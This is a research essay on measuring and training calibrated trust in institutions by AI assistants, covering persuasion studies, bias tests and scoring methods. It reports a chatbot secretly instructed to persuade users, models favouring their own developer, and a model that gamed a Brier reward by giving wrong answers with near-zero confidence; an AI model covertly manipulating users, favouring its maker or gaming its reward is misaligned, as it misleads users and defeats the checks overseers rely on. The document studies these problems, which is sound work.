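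In a 2021 paper in *PNAS*, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features. People who read about the bad features were less willing to take the vaccine, but they trusted health authorities more. The vague messages didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and they led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

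For a 2020 paper, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which they told some readers that a figure was uncertain. Those readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. An assistant that reports an official estimate should therefore give the range, if there is one, instead of saying that the true figure "could be higher or lower".

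In their 2020 paper *No Replication, No Trust?*, Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich found that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its findings had failed to replicate. The researchers then tried to restore trust by telling people about new transparency rules, explaining why replications fail, or saying that replication rates had since recovered. None of these clearly worked, although the studies were too small to rule out a modest effect.

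The three papers' findings are consistent with each other if people judge honesty and competence separately, as Mayer and colleagues' model of trustworthiness suggests. A health authority that describes a vaccine's side effects shows that it is honest, and the side effects aren't its fault. A field whose findings don't replicate looks less competent even if it explains the failures honestly.

The loss of trust in psychology may have been justified. Most of the psychology findings that the Open Science Collaboration re-tested failed to replicate, so a reader who had assumed that nearly all such findings hold up was trusting the field too much. But the experiments can't show whether people lowered their trust by the right amount. They may have lowered it too little, or so much that they distrusted well-supported findings too.

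None of the three papers studied an AI assistant, and an assistant's candor may have a different effect. An agency that admits a mistake may get some credit for honesty, but if an assistant reports the mistake, the assistant may get that credit while the agency only loses trust. If the agency disclosed the error itself, the assistant should say so. For example, describing the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2025 correction without saying that the bureau published it would make it look as if someone else had exposed the error.

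### Eight weeks with the same chatbot

Almost all of this evidence comes from studies of single conversations, but people may consult the same assistant for years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closest to studying that situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the chatbot without those instructions.

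The secret persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers gave some of the other participants one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which changed their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

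The effect was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never encountered it. But people whose earlier conversations suggested more such chances got more than twice as many persuasive messages as the rest and were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys found no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

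If trust in institutions works the same way, an assistant's passing remarks about an agency would do little, and a direct answer to "Can I believe the CDC?" would do much more. The comparison may not be exact, because official figures and advice probably come up much more often than basic income does, in questions about health, taxes and prices. An assistant that relies on an agency's figures every day also isn't arguing for anything, so users have less reason to resist. Velez and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the chatbot, but their results don't cover trust in any agency.

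A smaller experiment in the same project suggests that a focused conversation can affect opinions for weeks. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favorable or a balanced view. The favorable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. No comparable study has followed trust in an institution for more than a few weeks.

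### Did trust move in the right direction?

These experiments measured whether people's trust went up or down, but none compared it with how reliable the institution was, so they can't show whether trust became better calibrated. The health agency in the earlier example was right in 97% of its counts and 57% of its forecasts. If a user gave every statement it made a 75% chance of being right before talking to an assistant and 85% afterwards, a survey would record a 10-point gain in trust. But the user's error would have shrunk from 22 points to 12 on the counts and grown from 18 to 28 on the forecasts.

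A better experiment would ask people how likely an agency's official statements are to be true, before and after they talk to an assistant. If later evidence had already shown each statement to be true or false, researchers could check whether people had learned to tell the agency's reliable statements from its unreliable ones. Asking again after several months would show whether they could still tell the difference.

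In the experiments on election rumors and on the shootings, the researchers treated people's suspicions as false, so a model that praised every institution could have done well. A fair test would also include cases in which officials were wrong, such as Michigan's assurances about the water in Flint in July 2015. People who ask an assistant about those assurances should then trust the state's environment department less.

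## How could one test whether an assistant's trust is calibrated?

One could test this directly by collecting past statements from many institutions, asking the assistant how likely each one is to be true, and comparing its answers with which statements turned out to be true. Nobody appears to have published such a test for governments and agencies, but researchers studying news sources, forecasting and political bias have built most of the parts. The main missing part is the collection of statements, sorted by institution and kind, with a verdict on each.

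### Collecting the statements

The test should use statements whose truth became clear only after the assistant's training data ends, because otherwise the assistant may just repeat an outcome from that data. For example, text from late 2025 reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its job figures for May and June of that year, so a model trained on that text could doubt the first estimates because of hindsight rather than good judgment. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing models on questions that were still open during their training.

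Researchers outside a company often don't know exactly what a model has read. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a partial solution. To test Gemini 2.5 Flash on false claims about events from before its training cutoff, the researchers first checked which claims the model had a factual basis for judging, then scored it only on the 105 false claims where it had none.

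Most fresh statements, such as monthly job figures and forecasts for next year, can be checked soon after they are made. Downing's team had to follow new drugs for a median of nearly 12 years, so a test limited to fresh statements could show little about drug safety. A developer could train a model only on text from before 2012 and ask it about drugs approved around then, but that would test a different model from the one people use.

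Scorers should take every checkable factual statement of a given kind that an agency made in a given period, to avoid collecting only famous mistakes. They should show the assistant the statement's text, so that the test measures its trust and not its memory of what the agency said. If the assistant can search the web, scorers need to block pages published after the statement.

### Asking with and without the name

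The test would present each statement to the assistant twice, in separate conversations, once with the institution's name and once without it. Suppose the assistant gives a ministry's statements an average probability of 60% without the name and 90% with it, and 75% of them prove right. Adding the name multiplied the odds by six (from 1.5 to 9), but the ministry's record justified only doubling them (from 1.5 to 3).

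Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, came closest to this, using 132 news outlets instead of agencies. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them what figure a particular outlet had given, and asked again. The models should have changed their answers more for outlets that professional raters consider reliable, but the correlation between an outlet's reliability and the size of the change was only between 0.02 and 0.06, where 1 would be perfect. Newer and larger models did no better, although the newest model tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old.

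The models might have assessed the outlets' reliability incorrectly, or assessed it correctly but not used that assessment in their answers. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers had the models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional ones, so the models had some information about the outlets' reliability. But the correlation between a model's own ratings and how far its answers moved was only 0.46, so the models often failed to use that information. A test of trust in agencies should collect such ratings too, because better information about agencies would correct only the incorrect assessments, not the failure to use correct ones.

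Ashkinaze and colleagues made up their false figures by multiplying or dividing the right answer by two or three, so no outlet had published them. Actual official statements would make the test more realistic but would be harder to collect. The researchers note that nobody has large-scale data on how a source's reliability varies by subject.

Other experiments state a source's reliability in the prompt and check whether the model responds sensibly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two open-weight models how often a predictor was right on four-option questions. A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so by Bayes' rule its choice should have had no effect. Both models still moved substantially toward its choice, even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right.

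A model that responds to a source's stated reliability isn't necessarily calibrated. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and in 58.6% when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. The change is in the right direction, but the researchers call it sensitivity rather than calibration because they invented the percentages. Outside the laboratory, an assistant has to work out an agency's reliability for itself.

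How researchers obtain the probability also matters. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared measures of confidence in multiple-choice tests. The probabilities that a model assigns internally to each possible answer were the best calibrated, and the percentages that models give when asked for their confidence were the worst. A test should record both where possible, because users never see the internal probabilities. It should also cover several languages, since the models were better calibrated in English than in the others.

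### Scoring the answers

Suppose an assistant assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 statements, and 70 of them are true. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Each true statement therefore adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81, so the score is (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25. An assistant that assigned 70% to every statement would score 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap between the first assistant's confidence and the share of statements that were true.

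The model that always gives 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which 30 statements to doubt. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports calibration error but doesn't use it to choose between methods, because a model that always gives the average rate can have an error of zero. Suppose a third model assigns 90% to 50 of the statements and 50% to the other 50, and 45 of the first group and 25 of the second turn out to be right. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.17, and its users know which half to check.

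Testers should calculate these scores separately for each institution and kind of statement. Measuring a gap to within five points takes about 140 statements in each group, and more if the statements share a cause of error, as monthly figures from the same survey do.

### Changing only the name

An assistant could score well overall and still show favoritism, for example by trusting one country's agencies too much and another's too little. A matched-pair test checks for this by giving the assistant the same statement and track record twice, changing only the institution.

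Researchers have run such tests on political opinions. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate their agreement with identical texts attributed to people of different nationalities. The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner agreed less when the supposed writer was Chinese. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses an extreme case from this research, in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position. It may therefore have been judging whether the opinion suited the speaker rather than distrusting Chinese people.

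A matched-pair test of trust should therefore use statements that either institution could plausibly make. It should also state the track record, as *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) did for fictional informants. Some differences between institutions could still be justified, and the prompt has to rule them out:

| Pair | Difference that the prompt should rule out |
|---|---|
| Statistical offices in two countries | One government punishes staff who publish bad news |
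| The same office under presidents of different parties | New appointees can change the figures before publication |
| The same agency in two periods | Its staff or procedures have changed |
| The assistant's developer and a rival company | One company has more to gain from the claim |

Nobody seems to have run these pairs with official statements. For developers, the nearest evidence is *Value Leakage*, which also tested career advice. A user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about how employees can reshape their jobs. When the user was considering leaving Anthropic, only 15% did. Each answer could be accurate by itself, so the bias is visible only when the two sets of answers are compared. OpenAI's models showed no such bias,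 and Google's showed a slight one against Google. However, the researchers had developed their tests mostly on Claude models, which makes the comparison between companies somewhat unfair to Anthropic.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests another check. When researchers told models they were Kingo, a fictional model, the models began to favor the fictional company that had supposedly trained them. A tester could tell an assistant that a rival company made it and see whether its trust in the two companies changes.

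A test can also vary the user, but one that uses only new accounts would miss any effect of the assistant's memory. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a study in which Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT about the midterm elections from their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The sources and tone were about the same, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

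### The developers' tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias, which are useful models for a test of trust but don't measure it. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company put about 500 questions on 100 topics to its models, with five versions of each topic from liberal and emotional to conservative and emotional. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

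- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The five faults don't include factual error. The test also doesn't cover which sources a model chooses, because OpenAI left out web search.

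Anthropic tests models with pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one to argue for the Republicans' health policy and one to argue for the Democrats'. A model does well if it gives both equally deep and helpful answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs and found the answers even-handed in 94% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

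Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these answers, including its own. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Both graders could still be wrong when they agree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

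Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 figure for its 5.5 models was 99%. When every model scores that high, the test can no longer show which is better.

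Outside researchers have run their own tests. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

An even-handed assistant can still be badly calibrated. Suppose one user asks for the case that the government's job figures are honest and another asks for the case that officials rig them. An assistant that wrote two equally persuasive essays would get the top score for even-handedness from Anthropic's grader, even though the evidence supports only the first essay. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but this score doesn't measure accuracy. A tester could adapt the method by asking about an agency once in a hostile tone and once in an admiring one, then checking whether the assistant is equally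 confident in the agency's statements both times.

### Turning prose into a probability

Most users get answers in words rather than percentages, so a test also has to measure how much trust the wording conveys. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on its wording. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and the model's internal confidence. If an answer makes two claims that sound 95% and 90% certain, and the model's confidence in them is 60% and 90%, its score is about 0.83.

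The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, adjusted for how often each model is confident. A score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, according to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calls the problem "largely unsolved" and proposes rewriting a model's answers so that the wording fits its confidence.

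In these studies, another language model usually estimates decisiveness. A panel of readers would provide better evidence, at least for checking the model's estimates. Each reader would see an answer and rate how likely it makes the official statement seem. Readers who already distrust the CDC might give a low number regardless of the answer, so some readers should see the same text with an invented agency's name. The panel should also see versions that differ only in their citations, because readers may take a link to a ministry as a sign of confidence.

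Terranova and colleagues found that people's interpretations of hedges are vague and vary between languages, so a test can't rely on the average interpretation alone. Suppose an assistant writes that an agency is "generally reliable" about statements that prove right 70% of the time. Half the readers take this to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%. The average is 70%, but each reader is off by 20 points and has a Brier score of 0.25, which is as bad as the overconfident assistant's in the earlier example.

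Panels can also look for slant. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors at Stanford in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. The agreement between parties makes the finding more credible, but impressions of slant can't show whether an answer was accurate.

### Training for it

Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this rewards accuracy alone and is likely to produce overconfidence, since a wrong answer gets the same reward however confident the model is. Rewarding a good Brier score fixes this, but if the model also chooses the answer, it can score well by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence in them. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence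 calibration* (2026), a small model trained only on the Brier score learned to do this, and ended up with almost perfect calibration and an accuracy of about zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a remedy by Damani and colleagues at MIT, who give the model 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence. A right answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with no confidence scores 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1. If the model's answers are right 70% of the time, it averages 0.45 by claiming 90% confidence and 0.49 by claiming 70%, so it scores higher when its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

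A model that judges an agency's statement doesn't choose the statement, so this loophole disappears and the Brier score alone should work. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a forecasting model this way on questions about real events, rewarding it after each outcome was known. The model's accuracy generally improved over eight days of training. Nobody has shown that such training improves trust in institutions, and a model that learned from forecasts might still misjudge a ministry's account of its own accident.

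Written principles can cover statements that no one can score yet. Anthropic describes rewarding Claude for answers that fit a list of traits, including that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". That trait could make answers about institutions less accurate. If one party is right about an agency, an accurate answer will sound partisan, and the trait would push the model to make it vaguer. A better principle would be to rely on each institution as far as its record on the kind of statement in question justifies, although the record itself would have to come from another source.

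Human ratings are the riskiest way to test calibration. If 70% of raters distrust an agency and prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings will make the model's answers distrustful too, regardless of how accurate the agency's statements are. Balancing the raters by party would only move the answers toward average public opinion. Raters are more useful for judging things they can check, such as whether an answer describes an agency's record correctly.

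Favoritism toward the developer may survive all of these methods. *Value Leakage* explains that a trainer can't detect this bias from a single answer, because it appears only when someone compares answers to matched questions. Developers could score matched pairs together during training and penalize differences between the answers.

### Who decides what is settled?

Every score depends on someone's judgment of which statements proved right, and that person has to trust some source. If the scorers accept the CDC's word on vaccines, an assistant that repeats the CDC will look well calibrated whether or not the agency is right. Professional ratings have the same weakness. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared models' opinions of news outlets with those of the website Media Bias/Fact Check, but treated the site's ratings as one professional standard, "not as ground truth". Ashkinaze and colleagues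 used a composite score that other researchers had built from several sets of ratings, which broadly agree. Combining ratings protects against one rater's mistakes, but not against a bias that all the raters share.

Scorers can reduce the problem by starting with statements whose outcome both the institution and its critics accept. Michigan eventually accepted the findings about Flint's water, for example, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its own corrections. For forecasts, scorers can write down in advance which figure will settle the question and when.

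For disputed statements, testers can recruit judges with opposing politics and calculate the score under each verdict. Suppose an assistant gives 100 statements 90% confidence, and 65 prove right, 25 prove wrong and 10 remain in dispute. Between 65% and 75% were right, so the assistant was overconfident by at least 15 percentage points, however the disputes are resolved. If instead 80 proved right, 5 proved wrong and 15 remained in dispute, the range would be 80% to 95%, and the test couldn't show whether the assistant was overconfident or underconfident.

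This works less well for the questions people argue about most. Judges with opposing politics might disagree about the CDC's autism page even though the evidence is strong. If scorers dropped every disputed statement, an interest group could remove a subject from the test just by objecting, as tobacco companies might have done with smoking and cancer. Scorers could require objectors to produce evidence, but then someone has to judge that evidence. A good score on undisputed statements is only weak evidence that an assistant's trust is calibrated on disputed ones, because agencies may be less reliable under political pressure.

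Every procedure requires judgment, but scorers can make theirs easy to check by publishing every statement, verdict and source. A critic who thinks 5 of 100 verdicts are wrong can then change them and recalculate. If the assistant gave all 100 statements a 90% probability, these changes would move the measured gap by at most five percentage points.
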